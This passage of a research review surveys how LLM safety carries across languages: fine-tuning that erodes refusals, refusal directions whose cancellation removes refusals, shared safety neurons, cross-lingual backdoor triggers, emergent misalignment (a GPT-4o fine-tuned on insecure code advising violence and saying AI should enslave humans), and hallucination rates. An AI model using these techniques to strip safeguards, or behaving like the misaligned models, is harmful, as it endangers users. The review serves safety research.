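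### Different kinds of damage

Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples and found that safety collapsed in every language, while Hawkins and colleagues used harmless examples and found that it rose in some cases and fell in others. These results are compatible because harmful examples directly train the model to comply with harmful requests, which weakens safety in every fine-tuned copy. Harmless examples don't teach the model how to respond to such requests, so any change in refusals is a side effect that depends on the model, the language and the settings.

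*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares harmless and harmful training data in the same models. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on harmless maths problems, text classification or code, and with more still when the researchers added harmful examples. The researchers treat the loss of safety as forgetting, in which new training overwrites something the model learned earlier. Hawkins and colleagues cite other work suggesting that the safety mechanism shifts but doesn't disappear, which would make it easier to restore.

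The two studies also measured compliance very differently. In Poppi and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.3% of English prompts before training, while the small models in the other study started between 30% and 83% in the examples above. Those prompts covered 44 topics, and one grader's verdict was enough. A cleaner comparison would train the same models on harmful and harmless examples in the same languages and use the same graders.

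The studies do disagree about how completely languages share their safety. If they shared it fully, training on the same harmless examples should have much the same effect in any language. Yet under the stronger setting, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 38.4% of English prompts after English training and 50.5% after Hindi training. Shared parameters can explain why damage spreads across languages, but something else must determine how much of it spreads.

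The content of the training examples also matters, because some weaken safety more than others even when all of them look harmless. Li, Song and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples in up to 65 languages by whether a model represented them more like unsafe answers or safe ones. They then trained four models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, on the fifth that scored safest. On average, these models gave 61% fewer harmful answers than models trained on a random fifth. A simpler filter, which used a single layer and didn't allow for differences between languages, achieved a 55% reduction, so allowing for those differences helped only a little. These results don't show how much safety the models lost overall, because they were compared with models trained on random examples rather than with the original models before fine-tuning.

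Developers can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) describes a method that adds parameter changes representing safety back to the model. After full fine-tuning on Hindi data and this repair, the model gave harmful answers to 0.51% of the prompts in one test. The average across five kinds of training data was 1.54%, nearly the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers had trained only a small set of parameters, the repaired models still averaged 5.85%.

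### Adapting a model to a new language

Many Indian-language models are built by fine-tuning another developer's model, so their developers face this risk. One well-known example is Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI released in May 2025 after fine-tuning Mistral Small on a mixture of tasks. Sarvam AI reported average gains of 20% on Indian-language tests and 21.6% on maths. There appears to be no published comparison of the model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

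Such a comparison would be most useful with Mistral's own finished assistant, which is built on the same base model as Sarvam-M. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* identifies that model as the base version of Mistral Small 3.1. A base model has only had pretraining, so it has few refusals to lose, and most of Sarvam-M's refusals must come from its later training. Garg and colleagues' tests show that Sarvam-M refuses harmful prompts about equally often in English and Hindi, but not whether adaptation changed those refusal rates. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Reasoning LLM)*, the company has since withdrawn the model from its own service and directs users to a newer one.

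Poppi and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after measurement when they tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that volunteers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. It complied with 0.9% of harmful prompts in English, 7.4% in Bengali and 2.9% in Turkish. The original Llama had complied with 1.3% in English and 9.5% in Bengali, so the fine-tuning did not visibly weaken safety in those languages. But it did not protect the model against later tampering. When the team copied in the harmful parameters they had found earlier, compliance rose to 25.7% in English and 19.4% in Turkish, a language they had not used to find those parameters.

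In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 52,000 harmless instructions machine-translated into Newari, a language of Nepal written in Devanagari. To keep the model from relying on its earlier training in Hindi or Nepali, they also made two artificial languages, one by reversing every Newari word and the other by replacing English letters with Devanagari ones. They then tested each version on harmful prompts in English and in its new language.

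| Training language | Unsafe answers: English prompts | Unsafe answers: new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32% | 44% |
| Reversed Newari | 28% | 65% |
| English in Devanagari letters | 32% | 59% |
| Newari, with translation examples | 44% | 49% |
| Reversed Newari, with translation examples | 42% | 67% |

Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that learning a new language is enough to break a model's safety. Their main results don't establish this, because they include no score for the model before fine-tuning. The researchers also didn't train a copy on the same instructions in English. Since harmless English data can weaken safety too, the damage might come from the instructions rather than the language. The unsafe rates could equally be higher in the new languages because the original safety training never carried over to them.

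The translation examples give better evidence, because both versions of the model in each comparison had learned the same language. Adding these examples raised the rate of unsafe answers in English by 12 to 14 points. The change in the new languages was smaller and not statistically significant. Linking a new language more closely to English may therefore make the model more useful but weaken its refusals in English.

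The researchers also fine-tuned a GPT-4o model through OpenAI's service on 4,000 harmless examples. The model then gave unsafe answers to 7% of the prompts in English and 31% in the new language. They again give no score from before the training, but the model evidently kept most of its refusals in English.

This is thin evidence for a risk that affects so many models. Lemofouet and colleagues cite only this study in the part of their review on training models in new languages, and they warn that adapting models to African languages without renewing their safety training may make them less robust. Renewing it is a sensible precaution, though the Turkish model suggests that damage is not inevitable. A developer adapting a model to Hindi would need to test it before and after adaptation on the same prompts, in English and Hindi and preferably in other languages its users speak.

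### When narrow bad training leads to broad misbehaviour

Training on one kind of bad example can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions and said that AI should enslave humans. This goes beyond a loss of refusals, because the user had not asked for anything harmful.

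Only one study appears to have tested whether the effect crosses languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya model on insecure text in English and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misbehaviour spread to all the languages and was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a pattern the paper linked to it.

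*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a possible reason for the uneven spread. The closer a test prompt was to the bad training examples in the original model's internal representation, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the same pattern holds across languages, bad training in English should do the most harm in languages the model represents similarly to English. Better transfer would then have a downside, because a model that handles Hindi more like English could also show more of its English-trained misbehaviour in Hindi.

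That prediction still needs a direct test with larger models and with bad examples in languages other than English. The same study found no single direction of misbehaviour that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another, so the pattern in Tiny Aya may not exist in the same form in other models.

Deliberate tampering can cross languages too. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *TUBA* that hidden triggers planted in one or two languages also worked in others.

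## Measurements of the refusal signal inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Hindi that it refuses in English, the answer alone does not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. To find out, researchers look at the numbers the model computes before it starts to answer. This requires full access to the model, so the studies here all use open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

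### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. Researchers usually read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole request and before it begins its answer.

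To find the refusal direction, they run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average of h(x) over harmful prompts) − (average of h(x) over harmless prompts)

Here h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x at a chosen layer and token. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would then be (4, −1).

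A new prompt's score along this direction is the dot product of its hidden state with r, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A prompt with the hidden state (4, 1) scores 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 15, and one with (1, 3) scores 4 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 1, so the first is much more like the harmful prompts.

Researchers compare the directions for two languages using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

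Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction affects whether a model refuses requests. When they cancelled it in models working in English, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused even harmless ones.

Two problems complicate the comparison of languages. The formula compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refusals with answers, so the direction may reflect the recognition of harm as much as the decision to refuse. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions as an open question, because later work found several that control refusal independently.

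### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared English with 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba but not Hindi. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and computed each language's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then tested the models on 572 other harmful prompts per language.

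In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel at the layers that mattered most for refusal. Cancelling the direction found in English, German, Chinese or Thai also removed most refusals in the other languages. The second result is better evidence of a shared signal, because directions could be parallel without the model using them. It also fits Poppi and colleagues' finding that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in others.

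The similarity may be somewhat overstated for languages in which the models rarely refuse. Before computing a direction, the team discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. This makes sense when looking for a refusal signal, but it means the Yoruba direction came from the prompts the model was most likely to refuse.

If the languages share a refusal signal, something else must explain why models comply more often in some of them. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in languages other than English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

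| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: complied | Llama: separation | Gemma 2 9B: complied | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

In both models, English has the highest separation between harmful and harmless prompts and the lowest compliance with harmful ones, as the explanation predicts. But Llama separates Yoruba prompts better than German ones, even though it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same reversal occurs in Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group close to the harmless ones, which raises the silhouette score without making the two groups easy to tell apart. If they are right, the silhouette score cannot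 show how safe a model is in a given language.

The harmful prompts that the models had answered provide more direct support. Their hidden states lay between those of harmless prompts and those of harmful prompts the models had refused. Shifting these hidden states towards the refused group reduced compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25% in six languages. Some of these figures are based on very few prompts. In German, for example, Gemma had complied with only about 8 of the 572 harmful prompts.

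### Weaker effects in Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text. In October 2026, Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian is in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, and the other two are in class 1. Ivanova used one model, Qwen2.5 14B, and did not test Hindi.

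The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include confused or useless replies. In Belarusian, only 16% of answers counted as successful attacks. The gap between the two rates could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably handles less well.

Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the model's hidden states. The last column shows the percentage by which this reduced compliance, for example (88 − 41) / 88 ≈ 53% in Bashkir.

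| Language | Complied: before | Complied: after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 96% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 53% |

Ivanova interprets this as evidence that the English direction has limited effect in languages the model represents poorly. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar result with Gemma, where adding the English direction cut compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

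Measured by the number of prompts affected, however, the direction found in English still has a large effect in Bashkir and Tajik, two languages with very little text. Adding it changed the result for 47 of every 100 prompts in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik. In Belarusian it changed only 23, but the model had complied with few Belarusian prompts to begin with.

It is less clear that the model had recognised any harm in those prompts, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Neither study reports how often that happened. A model that refused half of all Tajik prompts, harmful or not, would produce the same figure.

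Ivanova also tested transfer the other way, by computing refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts and cancelling them in other languages. Cancelling the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, where compliance was 5.9% afterwards. Cancelling the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, so that direction must contain part of the signal that the model uses in those languages. The Tajik results do not support Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages with very weak safety do not reliably affect refusal in any language.

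The choice of layer also affects the results. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir and English signals were unrelated (cosine similarity of about −0.01). But the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 could wrongly conclude that the model had no refusal signal in Bashkir.

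The prompts were machine-translated. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three target languages, so she checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident about the Bashkir translations, and errors in them could explain some of the missing refusals.

### How much of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026, reports much worse results. The study covered Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, but not Hindi, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a second version of each to fit the local culture.

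The main measure is the retained component, the share of the English refusal direction that reappears in another language:

retained component = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The dots stand for dot products. If the two directions were identical, the result would be 100%. If they were unrelated, it would be 0%. A negative result means that harmful prompts in the other language score lower on the English direction than harmless ones do. For the literal Swahili translations in Llama, the calculation is

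4.7303 / 17.3232 ≈ 27.3%

In the other 11 combinations of language and model, the retained component ranged from −7.4% to 8.6%. The researchers conclude that safety training in English barely carries over to these languages inside the model.

A low figure is hard to interpret without the same measurement in a language where refusal works well. If German also retained only 10% of the English signal, either the measure would be flawed or a model would need very little of that signal to refuse. The researchers say no suitable comparison language exists for models of this size. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 10.0% in Thai, so either language could have been the comparison.

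Results for Indian languages allow a rough comparison. The retained component equals the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by the length of the other language's direction relative to the English one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, published both quantities for Sarvam-30B, an Indian model with 30 billion parameters. At the middle layer they examined, the cosine similarity between English and the Indian languages was about 0.90. The English direction had a length of 37.4, and those for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had lengths of 22 to 25. The retained component would therefore be between

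0.90 × 22 / 37.4 ≈ 53% and 0.90 × 25 / 37.4 ≈ 60%

This is far above the figures for African languages, so the gap may be real. But Sarvam AI built this model for Indian languages, and the two studies used different prompts and layers.

The choice of harmless prompts could also have lowered the figures for the African languages. Kompella and Mahajan matched each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and translated both. The African study took its harmless prompts from a safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel sentences for Twi, and general instruction datasets for the other three languages. Each of its directions therefore reflects the difference between two datasets as well as the difference between harmful and harmless content. The directions for two languages could be unrelated only because the dataset differences were not the same in both.

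This problem also weakens the finding about culture. The directions for the literal and the culturally adapted prompts were almost identical in every language, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The researchers take this to mean that the models represent both versions alike. But both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, so an unusual set of harmless prompts would make the directions similar even if the models represented the two versions differently.

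The models split Amharic script into so many fragments that some of their answers contained no real words. A weak refusal signal in Amharic may therefore be part of a general failure to process the language. In all four languages, the researchers measured the directions without changing them, so they could not test whether changing them would affect refusals.

### Recognising harm in Hindi without refusing

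Three studies from 2026 included Hindi. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Amharic. The table gives the refusal rates in English and Hindi.

| Model | Harmful refused: English | Hindi | Harmless refused: English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
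| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 92.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 67.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 66.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% |

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages with plenty of text and 43.9% in six with very little. To test whether the models had failed to detect the harm in the prompts they answered, Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the first ten languages combined and scored the prompts in the other languages along it.

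They used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including those where the models seldom refused.

The scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, which could explain the missing refusals. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6. If harmful prompts in English score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, the model refuses only the harmful ones. If the scores in Swahili are 5 and 1, the two groups are still easy to separate, but the model refuses neither. In that case, lowering the threshold for Swahili would fix the missing refusals, even if the model got no better at recognizing harm.

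Aziz and colleagues tested a fix based on this idea in the six smallest languages, which do not include Hindi. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set a threshold, then added the direction only to prompts that scored above it. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The models still answered a third of the harmful prompts, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, 94% of these prompts had scored below the threshold. In Qwen, 68% had scored above it and the model answered them even with the direction added, so resetting the threshold would not have prevented those answers.

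These results are hard to reconcile with the African study. A low retained component is compatible with a high AUC, since small differences in score can separate two groups if the scores vary little within each group. But Amharic had a negative retained component in Llama, which means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. That should produce an AUC below 0.5 or close to it, and the AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found were all much higher. They translated the same harmless prompts into every language, so the mismatched datasets in the African study are a likely cause of the conflict, though the studies also used different layers.

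Balani and Panda raised a different objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (September 2026). The harmless prompts in Aziz and colleagues' data were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate the two by wording alone. Balani and Panda trained a simple classifier on a model's hidden states in English and applied it to nine other languages, once with easy prompts of that kind and once with XSTest, whose harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for five of the languages.

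| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: easy | Qwen: hard | Aya Expanse 8B: easy | Aya: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Harmful and harmless prompts remained fairly well separated in Hindi. In Qwen, a harmful Hindi prompt scored higher than a harmless lookalike 93% of the time. Separation fell much more in Telugu, and in Amharic the classifier did little better than guessing. Good separation on easy prompts therefore does not prove that a model recognises harm in a low-resource language.

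Balani and Panda argue that poor translation cannot explain the pattern, because Telugu, Vietnamese and Arabic had almost the same translation quality but Telugu lost five to ten times as much. They measured quality by translating the prompts back into English and counting matching character strings. This could miss a change to the one word that makes a request harmless, and lookalike prompts often depend on such a word. The Telugu figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.90 in Qwen. The paper describes the harmful half of XSTest as safe requests, but this appears to be a mistake in the description rather than in the experiment.

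Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states separated plainly harmful Hindi prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, yet the model refused only 66.3% of the harmful prompts. In most cases where it did not refuse, the harm signal was therefore probably present but did not lead to a refusal. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the studies behind them used different translations and Balani and Panda ran a compressed version of the model.

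Kompella and Mahajan found signs of the same failure in Sarvam-30B. They computed a second direction from the difference between answers in which the model refused and those in which it complied. In Hindi, this direction was almost unrelated to the one that separated harmful from harmless prompts (cosine similarity 0.06). Recognising harm and refusing therefore appear to be separate steps in this model, so it can recognise a harmful prompt and still fail to refuse.

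They could still restore many refusals by strengthening the first step. From the harmful prompts in the five Indian languages, they took ones the model had answered and added the harm direction throughout the answer. The model then refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. The test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%.

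Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its 128 specialised components, called experts, at each layer. In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most closely tied to harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At the last layer, at most two were, so the languages seem to diverge between the middle and the end of the model. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this is why refusal can fail in only one language, but they did not test that by changing which experts the model used.

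Garg and colleagues used a safety-test note to restore many of Qwen3 32B's refusals in Kannada. This result also suggests that a model can recognise harm without refusing.

### Safety neurons that languages share

Researchers can also look for individual parts of a model that support refusal in several languages, which *Who Transfers Safety?* (February 2026) calls shared safety neurons. In that paper, a neuron is one row or column of a weight matrix in the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens.

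To find a language's safety neurons, the team switched neurons off and measured how much the model's internal output changed. They kept the 3% in each layer with the largest effect on harmful prompts, then discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. Few remained, because more than 90% of the top neurons for ordinary requests were also in the top group for harmful ones. A language's shared neurons are the safety neurons it has in common with English.

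Switching off the shared neurons raised average compliance in six languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 8B, and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference, so the shared neurons do affect refusal. But they are only part of the mechanism, because switching off all of each language's safety neurons raised average compliance by much more, 26 points in Qwen and 37 in Llama. That average includes English, but the difference is too large for English alone to explain.

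The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, which contain 0.51% to 0.57% of the model's parameters. The training data consisted of 802 harmful English requests with refusals, along with translations into other languages. For comparison, they also trained random neurons on the same data, and the English safety neurons on the English data alone. The table shows average compliance over seven languages on one of their two tests.

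| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 15.6% | 30.2% |
| Safety neurons, English and translated data | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Random neurons, same data | 1.5% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Safety neurons, English data only | 42.9% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| All parameters | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Training about half a percent of the parameters improved safety at least as much as training all of them, and did far less damage to Gemma's general ability. Gemma's average MMLU score over five languages was 79.0 before training, 79.4 after training only the safety neurons and 12.9 after training the whole model. The team gives examples of harmless requests that a trained model still answered, but doesn't report how often trained models refused such requests. Some of the gain in safety could therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

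The random neurons also gave good results, especially in Gemma and Llama, so most of the improvement in those two models must have come from the refusals in several languages. Choosing the right neurons added less.

Training the neurons that languages share does not guarantee that English safety examples will help in other languages. Training on English examples alone cut average compliance by three-quarters in Llama but raised it more than fivefold in Gemma. On the second test, English-only training again helped Llama and hurt Gemma, and it made Qwen slightly worse.

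Adding other languages to the training data made transfer more reliable, even to a language left out of it. The team retrained Llama several times, leaving out one language each time and testing the model on it. Compliance on the two tests fell from 66–73% to 13–15% in Bengali, and from 27% and 56% to 7% and 14% in Nepali. The study did not include Hindi, but Nepali is related to Hindi and uses the same script.

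## Counts of false statements in answers in different languages

A model that answers a question in Hindi can still get the facts wrong, which refusal rates don't measure. To measure accuracy, researchers count hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in two kinds of answer.

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory and its statements should be true. In a grounded test, the model is also given a document and its answer must keep to it. If the document gives the wrong date for a battle and the model corrects it from memory without saying so, the answer is true but counts as a hallucination. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents before answering, depends on the model keeping to those documents. Tamber, Bao and colleagues note in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported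 information even when the document is relevant.

### How researchers check an answer

Short closed-book answers are the easiest to check, because a program can compare them with a reference answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Long answers mix true and false statements, so researchers have to check them piece by piece. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had one model split biographies written by another into single facts and compare each with Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports 15 of a biography's 20 facts, the biography scores 75%.

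Other teams train a detector to label each token in an answer as supported or unsupported by a document. This works whether or not the model that wrote the answer was given the document. In a closed-book test, the model answers without it, so the detector may flag a true statement just because the document doesn't mention it.

Answers also vary in length between languages, and a longer answer has more room for errors. Suppose that a model writes 400 tokens in English, 40 of them unsupported, and 150 tokens in Sindhi, 15 of them unsupported. The English answer contains more errors, but the rate adjusted for length is the same:

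40 / 400 = 15 / 150 = 10%

Some studies instead report the share of answers with at least one unsupported token, which depends heavily on answer length. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 100-token answer has a 63% chance.

### Two studies with opposite results

The largest closed-book study is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025). It covers 30 languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Sindhi, and 11 open models from six families with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles, and the models answered them without access to the articles. A detector then compared the answers with the articles.

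Detectors make mistakes, so the researchers corrected each language's count:

estimated rate = (P × D) / (R × N)

- D is the number of tokens the detector flagged, and N is the total number of tokens in the answers.
- P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated.
- R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags.

For example, if the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with a precision of 80%, about 80 of them are real hallucinations. If its recall is 50%, it has missed about 80 more, so the estimated total is 160 hallucinated tokens, or 16% of the text.

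The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%. A language's rate did not correlate with its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but not at a higher rate.

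Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that hallucination rates in grounded answers differed clearly between languages. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia text and a question whose answer appears word for word in the text. They tested five open models on 1,000 questions each in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The table leaves out German, whose rates were between those for English and Danish.

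| Model | Unsupported tokens: English | Danish | Icelandic | Answers affected: English | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3% | 17% | 36% | 7% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1% | 8% | 17% | 2% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% | 8% | 20% | 3% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1% | 7% | 18% | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 2% | 7% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 19% |

The 60% figure for Icelandic is the share of answers with at least one unsupported token, so it isn't comparable with the 5.83% for Sindhi, which is a share of tokens. The Icelandic figure also comes from a model far smaller than the ones most people use.

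### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Neither length adjustment nor model size explains the conflict. Icelandic answers have far more unsupported tokens than English answers even in proportion to length. Small models did worse in both studies, but the gap between English and Icelandic remains at 70 billion parameters.

The type of task could affect the results, since closed-book answers depend on recalling facts, rather than on reading a text in the language as grounded answers do. But Chataigner and colleagues did find a gap on a closed-book task too. They asked six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya-23 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. They translated the answers into English and checked them against the English Wikipedia. The average score was 71.8% in English, 69.3% in five other high-resource languages,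 61.3% in a middle group that includes Hindi, and 47.6% in a low-resource group that includes Bengali, Tamil and Swahili.

The choice of languages probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Ul Islam and colleagues left out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, where a gap is most likely, because GPT-4 wrote them too badly to produce test data. But Chataigner and colleagues found an 8-point drop between their high-resource and middle groups. Ul Islam and colleagues included 11 of the 13 languages in those groups, so something else must have hidden the gap in their results.

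Differences in the questions are one possible explanation. GPT-4 wrote each language's questions from articles in that language's own Wikipedia, so the models answered different questions in Sindhi and in Hebrew. If the Sindhi questions were easier, they would have lowered the Sindhi rate. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, which is a fairer comparison, though most of those people are American or speak English.

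The detector is another candidate. Its estimated recall in Hebrew was only 33%, with a precision of 83%, so the correction multiplied the Hebrew count by

0.83 / 0.33 ≈ 2.5

The correction factor for Sindhi was about 1.2. Before correction, the two rates would have been roughly 6.7% and 4.9%, so most of the difference between the highest and lowest rates comes from the correction. The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of precision and recall, which for 25 of the languages come from errors that GPT-4 deliberately inserted into text. Models' own errors may be harder or easier to detect.

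The researchers tested this in five high-resource languages by recalculating the rates using human-labelled errors. The two sets of rates correlated at 0.83, but both use the same counts of flagged tokens, so they would tend to agree even if the precision and recall estimates were poor. In German, the rates based on human labels were about a quarter lower than the original rates.

Thoresen and Smart's detector has a similar weakness. They report its accuracy in Danish and German (about 90% in each) but not in Icelandic, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less text. In the table, the best model has a rate of 15% in Icelandic, so if false alarms are equally common for every model, they affect at most about 15% of Icelandic tokens. At least 21 of the 36 percentage points for Qwen3 0.6B would then be genuine errors, compared with a rate of 3% in English. For the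 larger models, false alarms could account for most of the gap between Icelandic and English.

The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence against it, at least in small and older models. The study of 30 languages shows that the amount of web text in a language poorly predicts the measured rate of false statements. But models could still be less accurate in low-resource languages, because differences between languages in the questions asked and in the detector's accuracy could produce the same result.

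### The effect of the reference text on Hindi results

The size of the gap also depends on the reference text. When Chataigner and colleagues checked biographies against the Wikipedia edition in the same language, the score for Hindi's group fell from 61.3% to 47.8%. That drop is larger than the gap between the high-resource and middle groups. The lower figure probably overstates the errors, because a fact missing from the Hindi Wikipedia may still be true. Differences of 2 or 3 points mean little, because English scores ranged from 70.3% to 73.7% across different ways of running the test that should give nearly identical results.

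The score also penalises biographies with fewer than ten facts, to stop a model from scoring 100% with one safe statement. Answers in the low-resource group contained 34 facts on average, compared with 82 in English, so short answers may explain part of the lower score. If the penalty is ignored, the averages imply about 23 unsupported facts per English biography and 18 per biography in the low-resource group. The low-resource biographies would contain fewer errors in total, but a much larger share of their content would be wrong.

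The study of 30 languages provides weak evidence about Hindi. It has only 367 Hindi questions, fewer than for any other language, because few Hindi articles met the requirements for length and editing history. The detector's precision on the GPT-4 test data was also lowest in Hindi, at 68%, so about a third of the tokens it flagged were not hallucinations.

In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) translated everyday English conversations into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin and had six models reply. They report very few hallucinations in Mandarin and significantly more in Hindi and Farsi.

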